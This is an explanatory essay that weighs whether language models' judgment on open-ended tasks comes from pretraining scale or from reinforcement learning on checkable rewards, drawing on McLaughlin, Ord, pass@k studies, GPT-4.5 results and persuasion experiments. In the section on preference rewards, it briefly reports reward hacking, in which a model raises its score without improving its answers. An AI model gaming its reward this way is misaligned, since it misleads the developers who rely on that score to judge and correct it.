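# Does judgment in language models come from pretraining at scale rather than from reinforcement learning on checkable rewards?

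## What is being claimed, and what do the two kinds of training do?

Developers build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. Its developers then train it further, partly by rewarding good answers. Since 2024, much of that reward has come from automatic checks, such as whether an answer matches the key or a program passes its tests. Researchers disagree about which stage gives a model its skill at tasks that can't be graded automatically, such as writing an essay, advising a friend or making sense of a social trend.

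The boldest statement of the case for scale is *The Problem with Reasoners*, which Aidan McLaughlin, then chief executive of a start-up called Topology, published in November 2024. It also appeared as *The problem with OpenAI's o1 reasoners*. OpenAI had released o1 in preview form two months earlier. It was the first prominent "reasoner", a model that has learned through rewards to write out a long chain of working before it answers. McLaughlin wrote that if the industry builds better reasoners but no larger models, AI "will forever be stuck at GPT-4-level" for ten kinds of work (OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023). His list includes corporate strategy, writing a hit philosophy paper, understanding social trends, giving feedback on an essay, soothing a hurt friend and giving career advice.

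### McLaughlin's argument

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. It works best where the score is clear and frequent. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed every human chess player by playing against itself, which worked because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. McLaughlin recalled wondering at school how to do the same for philosophy essays. If the reward were a teacher's grade, the program would never surpass the teacher, and real breakthroughs in philosophy are far too rare to train on.

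Some language tasks do have clear scores. Python code runs or fails, the proof language Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and old exams come with answer keys. OpenAI had not published its method for training o1, but McLaughlin guessed that it used exactly these kinds of tasks. He supposed that OpenAI took a model like GPT-4, gathered many questions with known answers, and rewarded chains of reasoning that ended in the right answer. The main question was then whether skill gained this way would carry over to other work, and he concluded that such models "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training".

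His evidence for that was thin in places. He cited OpenAI's finding that o1-preview did worse at personal writing than the cheaper GPT-4o, along with weak scores on a test of emotional understanding. He also ran a small comparison, asking two models for a haiku about the singularity, the supposed moment when AI overtakes people. One was a preview of R1, a reasoner from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the other was Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary model told to think step by step. He could not tell which chain of reasoning came from the reasoner, and concluded that the training had not carried over. But the comparison used only one prompt and two poems, and similar chains of reasoning can produce results of different quality.

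One of his concessions also fits poorly with the conclusion. McLaughlin called o1-preview his joint favourite among all models and "great for out-of-distribution tasks", meaning tasks unlike those it trained on. He attributed this to size, as he supposed o1-preview was OpenAI's largest release since the original GPT-4, which it resembled in price and behaviour. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, and his observation could also fit a reasoning model whose training had carried over to other kinds of tasks.

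Finally, McLaughlin thought that larger models had improved across the board, but that companies had stopped shipping them because they are harder to train in the second stage, leave room for fewer attempts, and cost more to run. He doubted that GPT-4.5 would ever appear. It came out three months later, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) lists McLaughlin among the research contributors. OpenAI described the roles of the two stages much as he had. It said that scaling up "unsupervised learning", its name for the first stage, improves a model's knowledge of the world and its intuition, while scaling up reasoning helps with complex science and logic problems.

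### What pretraining and post-training do

Pretraining is the first stage. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token the writer actually used a little more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

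The usual measure of success is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss: the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a model reads "The kettle began to" and gives the actual next token, "boil", a probability of 0.40. That token contributes $-\ln 0.40 \approx 0.92$ to the loss, where lower is better. The contribution would have been 0.22 at a probability of 0.80 and 3.00 at 0.05. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 0.40 would have an overall loss of 0.92. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports a loss close to that, 0.91, for GPT-4 on the company's own code.

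Scale means the parameters, data and computation that a developer uses in pretraining. More of each lowers log-perplexity, but so do better methods and cleaner data, which means a model can improve without growing.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does not behave like an assistant. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a textbook on the second stage, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with statements that Jeb Bush was governor of Florida, John McCain was a senator, Congress had set a deadline in a gambling law, and 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. The output includes the right answer but imitates a web page. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, names Bush, gives his dates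 in office and stops.

Everything after pretraining is post-training. Developers usually begin by collecting questions with good answers and training the model to imitate those answers, predicting them token by token with the same loss as in pretraining. The model learns from this to respond to questions with answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The kinds of reinforcement learning differ in where the score comes from.

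To create a preference reward, people read pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. In the standard form, the reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In August 2024, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it measures what looks good to raters, which is a stand-in for solving the problem. He added that such training cannot run for long before the model finds ways to raise its score without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

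In reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, which the literature calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a mechanical test replaces the reward model. DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case. The model might write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program compares each final answer with the key. If two match, they score 1 and the other six score 0, for an average of 0.25. Training then raises the probability of the two successful solutions, which beat the average by 0.75, and lowers the probability of the other six, which fell short by 0.25. Nobody has to read the reasoning. If all eight fail, none differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This is one reason the method needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

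A newer variety, the rubric reward, sits between the two. A model grades each answer against a written list of criteria, such as "addresses the user's stated worry" or "cites the relevant guideline".

According to Lambert's figures, R1's reinforcement stage took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the total, while pretraining the base model took 2.8 million hours. He adds that developers have since greatly increased reinforcement learning's share.

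### Tasks that no test can rank

An open-ended task has many acceptable answers of unequal quality and no mechanical test that ranks them. From here on, "judgment" means the ability to choose well among such answers.

McLaughlin's haiku is a good first case because part of it is checkable. R1's first line, "Machine mind awakens", has six syllables instead of the required five, though R1 counted five in its working. A program that counts syllables could catch that error, but it would give full marks to both a stale haiku and one that a reader remembers the next day, as long as both scan correctly.

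OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.5 includes an example of advice. A user writes that they are going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 offers two sentences of sympathy and asks whether they want to talk about it or would prefer a distraction. A second model replies with six numbered suggestions, beginning with an analysis of what went wrong. OpenAI presents the short reply as the better one, and it probably is for most people most of the time, though a student who has to retake the test soon might want the list. Both replies would pass a program that checked only whether they mention the test and contain no false statements.

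Interpretation is similar. Two answers might explain why people in some country now marry later using the same correct statistics, but one might emphasize the cost of housing and the other more years of study. Checking the statistics against a database wouldn't show which answer weighs the causes correctly.

A unit test is a short program that checks whether an answer meets a condition fixed in advance. In all three cases, the answers worth comparing either all pass or all fail. Someone could always write a stricter condition, but it would have to pick out the better poem or the wiser reply, so the person writing it would already have put the judgment into it. Karpathy gave the example of summarizing an article and asked how one would give the summary an objective reward.

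The boundary between work that can be checked mechanically and work that can't is less clear than McLaughlin's list suggests. The list includes investing in start-ups, but a bank balance eventually shows whether an investment paid off. Those results are few, take years to arrive, and depend on luck as much as on judgment in many cases. McLaughlin also pointed out that good programmers exercise taste that no unit test measures. Most real work includes some parts that tests can measure and some that they can't, and the dispute is about the second kind.

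### Four claims in one

McLaughlin's hypothesis contains four separate claims.

- The source claim: open-ended skill comes mainly from pretraining and grows with its scale.
- The no-transfer claim: training on checkable rewards does not improve open-ended skill. (Transfer is improvement on tasks of a kind that the training did not include.)
- The no-substitute claim: no other post-training signal can do for open-ended tasks what checkable rewards do for mathematics and code.
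- The stall claim: if base models stop improving, open-ended skills stop improving too.

The stall claim depends on the other three. If any one of them is false, a company that freezes its base model in January can keep improving the model's advice through post-training for the rest of the year. If the source claim is false, and models get most of their skill at advice from studying good examples in post-training, the freeze hardly matters because the company can buy more examples. If the no-transfer claim is false, training the model on mathematics during the year also improves its advice. If the no-substitute claim is false, the company can train on advice directly, using a preference or rubric reward in place of the unit test.

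Even if all three claims hold, they strictly imply only a slowdown. The no-substitute claim is a comparison with mathematics and code, where checkable rewards have produced very large gains. A preference reward could fall far short of those gains and still make a model somewhat better at advice each year, so progress would stall only if the weaker signals ran out too. A base model can also have abilities it does not yet show. Lambert compares base models to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. He says the best teams gain more during a season by improving everything around the chassis than they gain from one year's chassis to the next. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average over popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after its makers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. That average does not measure writing or advice, but if judgment lies dormant in base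 models in the same way, open-ended skill could keep rising for some time after pretraining stopped.

The stall claim is also conditional, since it implies that open-ended skills will stall only if pretraining has slowed. McLaughlin argued that it had, because almost nobody had shipped a model larger than GPT-4, and the philosopher Toby Ord later made a similar observation in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. But better methods and data can improve base models without making them larger, and Pachocki reports steep gains at OpenAI in 2026. So McLaughlin could be right about how judgment depends on pretraining and still wrong that open-ended skills will stall.

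### Who takes which side

McLaughlin's essay commits him to all four claims and to the premise about pretraining, but he may have since changed his mind. He now researches reinforcement learning at OpenAI and says he is interested in scaling up post-training and human feedback until they use as much computation as pretraining. This suggests he no longer thinks human feedback has little to add.

Caleb Biddulph, who posts on the forum LessWrong as CBiddulph, disputed the no-substitute claim in a reply to the essay. He argued that developers already know how to reward answers that people prefer, and that DeepSeek had done so in a late stage of R1's training.

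Pachocki comes close to the source claim. He says a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to draw out abilities the model already has. This is often called the elicitation view. He credits better pretraining with coherent paragraphs and fluent conversation in OpenAI's earlier models and, most recently, with gains in mathematics and cybersecurity. None of these gains measures how well a model chooses among answers when no test can determine which is better, so they are less direct evidence about judgment than about general ability. He also grants that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity at all. Lambert thinks the elicitation view describes light post-training well but fits less and less as companies put more computation into reinforcement learning.

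A fourth group doubts that imitating people is the right foundation. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitation can make a model competent at a great many tasks, but argue that it cannot carry the model past the people it imitates. They think rewards based on human opinion have the same limit, because a model cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. McLaughlin made the same point about the teacher's grade, but he concluded that models should be larger. Silver and Sutton instead want rewards based on consequences. A health assistant, for example, would learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. On this view, much of the work thought to be unmarkable is eventually marked by what happens to the person who took the advice.

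Sutton went further that September in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel suggested that the two sides could be reconciled if imitation gives a model a first guess good enough to get some answers right, and experience then improves it. Sutton rejected that as well. He argued that pretraining gives the model no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong, and there is nothing for a first guess to be about.

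## Why might predicting text teach judgment when a correctness check does not?

The theoretical case that pretraining teaches judgment starts from the choices made by the people who wrote the text. They had goals, and they repeatedly chose one sentence over another because of them. This is true even if, as Sutton argued, pretraining gives a model no goal.

### Learning from other people's choices

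Training text might include a draft that reads "It is perhaps worth noting that the bridge had failed two inspections", followed by the published article, which reads "The bridge had failed two inspections." When the model reaches the published version, it has to predict whether the editor kept the opening words. If it gives the cut a low probability, its loss goes up, so training favours anything inside the model that helps predict cuts. In another article, the same editor might leave a "perhaps" in place because nobody yet knows why the bridge fell. To predict both decisions well, a model needs some representation of the difference between a hedge that expresses real doubt and one that is there only because the writer was nervous.

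Predicting advice can also teach a model which details matter. Suppose a woman asks a newspaper columnist how to get her brother to repay a loan, and mentions in passing that he no longer comes to family dinners. The columnist's reply begins with the dinners. That choice serves as a label for the important detail, though nobody added one, because a model that assigned more probability to a paragraph about repayment schedules has a higher loss than one that predicted the dinners.

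Choices like these account for a small part of the loss. Most tokens follow from spelling, grammar and topic, and a model can lower its loss a long way by learning those before the editor's reasons matter. This is one reason to expect judgment to improve late and with scale, after the model has learned the easier patterns. But the argument only covers what training favours, and a model may reach a low loss some other way.

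Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think that models trained to predict text usually learn shortcuts. Their example is a model that reads "5+3=8; 2+1=3; 4+7=11" and learns that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, without learning to add. The editor example has the same weakness. A model could learn that this magazine deletes "perhaps" four times in five, and predict the edits fairly well without weighing anything. The shortcut fails in cases that depart from the pattern, and good advice often depends on those cases. Han and colleagues add that most text on the internet records people's conclusions but not how they reached them. They gave models simple tasks, such as sorting five items, in deliberately obscure programming languages, and supplied the rules and examples. Accuracy averaged 12% in one language and 29% in another, although the same models solve such tasks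 easily in Python. OpenAI's o1, which had the most reinforcement learning, performed best. The models date from 2024, so the scores are old, but the worry about shortcuts doesn't depend on them.

Some judgment never reaches the page at all. In early 2025, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute, gave the example of video editing. Instructions for the software are all over the internet, but the knowledge of what makes each cut look right arguably doesn't exist in any readable form. And what does reach the page includes plenty of bad judgment. A model trained on advice columns learns to predict the foolish columnist as well as the wise one. So prediction can at best give a model a range of advisers to imitate, and something later has to pick among them. (Whether it could ever advise better than all of them is a separate problem.)

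### How much signal each kind of training carries

Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards gives a model far less information per token. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution and a program marks it right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, and drops to 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Now suppose the model instead predicts 10,000 tokens of existing text at a loss of 0.9, roughly GPT-4's figure on OpenAI's code. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts that loss to 1.3 bits per token, so the whole passage carries about 13,000 bits of surprise.

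The best-known version of this comparison is in Ord's Oxford AIGI essay. He estimates that a token offers at most 16 bits at the very start of pretraining and about 3 bits for most of the run. For reinforcement learning, he starts from DeepSeek's R1, which used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition problem, depending on the version. That gives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Tasks that take a skilled person more than an hour might need a million tokens per attempt. He concludes that the move to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million.

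If a correctness check supplies so little information, a model should need few parameters to learn from it. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines, tests that prediction. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to train a model further with fewer computing resources. Developers freeze the original weight matrix $W$ and learn a small correction, so the model uses $W + \gamma BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and $\gamma$ is a constant. At rank 1, the lowest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. The company trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields at most 320,000 bits. Training a rank-1 correction with 3 million parameters achieved the same accuracy as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. When the company instead trained models to imitate larger sets of written answers, small corrections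 ran out of capacity and did worse than full training.

This is good evidence that reward training on mathematics needs very little storage, but weaker evidence that the training has little effect, since a small change to a large model's parameters can greatly change its behaviour.

The raw count probably also exaggerates the gap, because much of the surprise in text is noise. No amount of training will let a model predict which street a stranger lives on, and Ord says the exact wording of a hastily written comment is hardly worth learning. Pachocki says in the OpenAI post on perplexity that nobody knows how low the loss could go, but his figures allow a rough lower bound on the useful part. A later OpenAI model reached a loss of about 0.76 on the data where GPT-4 scored 0.91, so a better model could learn at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss. That comes to about 2,200 bits per 10,000 tokens, which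 is a sixth of the raw count but still a couple of thousand times more than a pass or a fail provides. Ord adds that developers can award partial credit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

A bit about success may also teach a model more than a bit about a street name. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, when pretraining would achieve nothing in that many. According to the post, training a model to imitate its own successful solutions works less well in practice than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides more bits by giving the model a loss on every token. The proposed explanation is that nearly all the information in a reward concerns the task,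 while the information from predicting each token mostly concerns incidental wording, which obscures the rest. The post also accepts Ord's arithmetic. A few relevant bits can change a model only slightly, so reinforcement learning works on tasks the base model can almost do already.

I find that persuasive about mathematics, but it doesn't help reinforcement learning with judgment.

If a reward is valuable because it measures only whether a proof is right, it carries no information about whether the proof is worth reading. Most of the information in pretraining text is trivia, but some of it reflects choices such as what an editor cut or how a columnist opened a piece. Ord puts GPT-4's training text at about ten trillion tokens. If only one token in 10,000 involved a choice of that kind, there would still be a billion such tokens. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 that went straight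 from base model to reinforcement learning, on 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt gave at most one bit of information, about whether the answer was correct, for a total of at most 5.3 million bits.

Ord's own guess is similar. He thinks the shortage of information will narrow the range of models' abilities without reducing their depth. He expects models to keep improving at whatever developers reward, but with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Only measurements can settle this hypothesis about transfer.

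The reward also carries little information because one number covers the whole attempt. If a solution's last line matches the key, simple versions of the training make all of it more probable, including any wrong turns, lucky recoveries and padding. In August 2024, Karpathy questioned whether open-ended problems have a usable reward at all. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, he wrote that nobody had convincingly achieved true reinforcement learning on a language model "in an open domain, at scale", because such problems have no equivalent of winning the game. Reasoning models soon succeeded in mathematics and code, but that did not resolve the problem for open-ended tasks such as telling a joke, another of his examples.

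Rewards that carry little information might also increase the computation needed to scale reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on this, so the exact ratio shouldn't be relied on much.

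### What a correctness check leaves alone

Even with unlimited attempts, a correctness check gives the same score to every correct answer. A standard piece of mathematics makes the consequence exact. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from the model they started with. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the old probability of answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ for the new one, $r(y)$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The aim is to maximize

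$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they separate. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so $r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

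$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Suppose a base model gives an elegant correct proof with probability 0.1, a clumsy correct proof with probability 0.3 and a wrong proof with probability 0.6. A correct proof gets a reward of 1, a wrong proof gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Answer | Before | Factor | Product | After |
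|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant and correct | 0.10 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Clumsy and correct | 0.30 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The model is now right 83% of the time, up from 40%, but it still writes three clumsy proofs for every elegant one. Weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the wrong answers vanish, leaving 25% elegant proofs and 75% clumsy ones. Changing the ratio requires scoring elegance. If the elegant proof earned a reward of 1.2 and everything else stayed the same, about one in three correct proofs would be elegant.

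Advice is the extreme case, because both replies to the student who failed a test would pass the same checks. Both therefore get the same factor, and the model still chooses between them exactly as the base model did. On this account, training on checks doesn't change a model's taste.

The formula assumes, though, that training can change each answer to each prompt independently. A real model produces all its answers with the same parameters, so training that makes it reread its working in algebra might also make it reread a user's letter before giving advice. It might equally make the model treat a grieving friend as a problem to solve. The formula is compatible with either outcome, so it can't establish the no-transfer claim.

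Real training also departs from the formula within a single task. A model learns only from the answers it writes, and in eight attempts at the proof above it would write, on average, about 2.4 clumsy correct proofs and 0.8 elegant ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which the more common correct solution turns up more often, gets more reinforcement and becomes more common still. So the elegant share of correct proofs may fall below one in four. The direction of this drift depends on the base model's habits, and if the base model had preferred elegant proofs, the drift would favour them.

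### Does reward training add ability or select it?

If training multiplies old probabilities, an answer with probability zero stays at zero. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that a family of these methods makes no progress when the base model can't produce any correct answer. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the dispute is about very rare answers.

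Researchers study it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@256 roughly indicates which problems it can solve at all.

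In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on checkable rewards, across mathematics, code and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
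| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled a model's reliability but shrank the range of problems it could solve. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 questions given enough attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and found that the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25. They conclude that the training makes a model find its good answers faster, but that its ability remains bounded by the base model.

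Their results are less uniform than that conclusion suggests. After comparable training, three of the six algorithms they tried matched or slightly beat the base model's 69.1% at 256 attempts, and the best reached 69.7%. Most of the decline in the table came after step 150, when reliability had little room left to improve. Their evidence that the base model already contained the trained model's lines of reasoning rests partly on the probabilities of sample answers to two problems.

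They also tested a model of similar size that had been trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, a method called distillation. It outperformed the base model at every number of attempts. Distillation trains a model to predict text, so in this experiment prediction widened the range of problems a model could solve where training with a correctness check had not, provided the text came from a more capable model.

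Yue and colleagues left open whether longer or better-designed training would surpass the base model. Chen and colleagues answered that the falling pass@256 is a misleading sign. Typical training makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already implies a pass@256 of 1 to fourteen decimal places. Further training on that problem can make the model solve it more reliably but can't noticeably raise pass@256, and it reduces the variety of solutions. In their own run, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

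They then looked for gains hidden beneath the average. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable during ordinary training, though a larger number went the other way. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Every attempt on such a problem is wrong, so the model learned purely by moving away from its mistakes. (R1's method of comparing attempts with their average would have ignored these problems.)

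The improvement is real but modest. The refined method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is three questions out of thirty, and gained 0 to 0.4 points on three larger benchmarks. The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and a single training set. In any experiment of this kind, some problems that look newly solvable may be ones the model could already solve, but rarely. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 in a row about 77% of the time.

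*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that the two descriptions can both be true. The chance of completing a long argument is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 30-step argument about once in 44,000 attempts. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model succeeds about once in five attempts. It can then solve a problem that was out of reach in practice, even though training taught it no new kind of step.

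The timing of training also seems to matter. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial tasks so that researchers at Carnegie Mellon could control all of the model's training data. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Adding a stage between the two, with material closer to the final tasks, also helped. With the same amount of computation, this stage plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

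In 2026 researchers still disagreed about whether training on checkable rewards can extend a model's abilities. *AGPO* (2026), a method that the Chinese retailer JD applied to search advertising, starts from the shrinking range and tries to prevent it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that in arithmetic the training changed the model's output probabilities but not its internal representations of reasoning errors. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-ordered series of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The evidence fits a middle position, in which ordinary training on checkable rewards mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, while training aimed at the edge of its ability can extend that range somewhat.

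Han and colleagues suggest that starting from imitation of human data may hold a model back. They trained two programs to play Go on a small board. One imitated the top 100 human players and then improved through reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitated play. The other learned from rewards alone. The second program beat the first in 66% of games when the penalty was 0.1 and in 92% when it was 0.5, so the first did worse when it was held closer to human play. They grant that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both could end up playing equally well. They also consider it infeasible to train a language model on rewards from scratch, because it would have to produce sensible sentences by chance, choosing from some 40,000 tokens at every step. Go also differs from tasks like career advice in that every game ends with a clear winner.

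That lack of a clear winner also limits what we can learn about judgment from the pass@k dispute. Counting a problem as solved because one attempt in 256 was right requires a check that can identify the right attempt. A base model asked to comfort a friend may well produce a wise reply somewhere in 256 attempts, but the friend reads only the first. For open-ended tasks, judgment is mostly the ability to select the good reply and put it first. Even if reinforcement learning only improves selection, it could make a model's advice much better, provided the score used in training ranked advice correctly.

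## Does open-ended skill grow with the size of the base model?

If open-ended skill comes from pretraining and grows with its scale, a much larger pretrained model given ordinary post-training should write better, give better advice and understand people better. OpenAI ran something close to this experiment with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. It pretrained the model with perhaps ten times as much computation as GPT-4 and did not train it to reason at length before answering.

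### GPT-4.5 as a trial of size

OpenAI claimed that GPT-4.5 wrote better than earlier models, had more emotional intelligence and made fewer things up. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), which mainly reports safety tests, internal testers found the model good at telling whether a user wanted advice or only wanted someone to listen, a skill that counts as judgment in the sense used here.

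The published evidence is weaker than the claims. OpenAI reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview from the day of the release, Chen gives rounder and higher figures of 60% for everyday use and almost 70% for productivity and knowledge work, so 63.2% is probably the rate for professional queries. OpenAI did not say how many testers or queries were involved.

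These margins are modest. In the standard formula for preference rewards, a 57% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.28 points, and a 63% win rate to 0.54. For two of the three kinds of query, testers still picked the smaller model about 43% of the time.

The gain in knowledge was much larger. On PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly, compared with 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. It made things up 19% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. But o1, an earlier reasoning model, made things up almost as rarely, at 20%, even though it answered fewer questions correctly.

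Chen also told Kantrowitz that there are areas "like creative writing where this model outshines reasoning models". McLaughlin's argument predicts this, but Chen gave no figures, and the difference may have arisen because size made GPT-4.5 a better writer or because reasoning training made the other models worse. The second explanation would fit o1-preview's weak results at personal writing. GPT-4o is therefore a better comparison, since OpenAI trained neither it nor GPT-4.5 to reason at length.

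GPT-4.5 lost the best-known public comparison with an older GPT-4 model. Karpathy posted five prompts, each with one answer from each model, and asked his followers to choose between them without knowing which was which. He picked prompts for humour and creativity, where he expected the larger model to be stronger. The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* reports that GPT-4.5 won one vote with 56% and lost the others with 43%, 35%, 35% and 36%, averaging 41% across all five.

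Karpathy suggested that voters with good taste may have noticed something the majority missed, that the differences may have been imaginary, or that five examples may have been too few. He still found GPT-4.5 more inventive than its predecessor and laughed more at its jokes, though he knew which model he was using. His first explanation may be right, but it makes the source claim hard to test. If only skilled readers can see the improvement, neither his poll nor OpenAI's preference rates would measure it well. The right evidence would then be a blind comparison by editors or comedians.

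Even a clear win for GPT-4.5 would not have isolated the effect of size. OpenAI credited the model's pretraining gains to better architecture and optimization as well as to more computation and data. It also credited new post-training techniques, which used data from smaller models, with improving "steerability, understanding of nuance, and natural conversation". By OpenAI's account, then, part of the model's emotional intelligence came from post-training. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news summary, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Fresher data, a common confound in such comparisons, probably matters little here because GPT-4.5's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, sixteen months before its release.

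### Persuasion with post-training held constant

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need to give base models of many sizes the same post-training and measure the quality of their output by people's responses. The two studies that come closest are about political persuasion. There are many acceptable ways to argue for abolishing the electoral college, and no program can rank them, but a survey can measure how much each one changes people's minds.

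In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults. Twenty-two were open base models from five families, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. They used the other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, as their developers supplied them. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten policy positions. Participants read one message or none, then rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale.

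A message from a model of average size moved people 5.8 points towards its position. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, growing from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters raises persuasiveness as much as growing from 70 billion to 700 billion, though the second step adds ten times as many parameters.

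A curve that flattens even faster fits the data slightly better. Extended beyond the models tested, it implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba small enough to run on a laptop.

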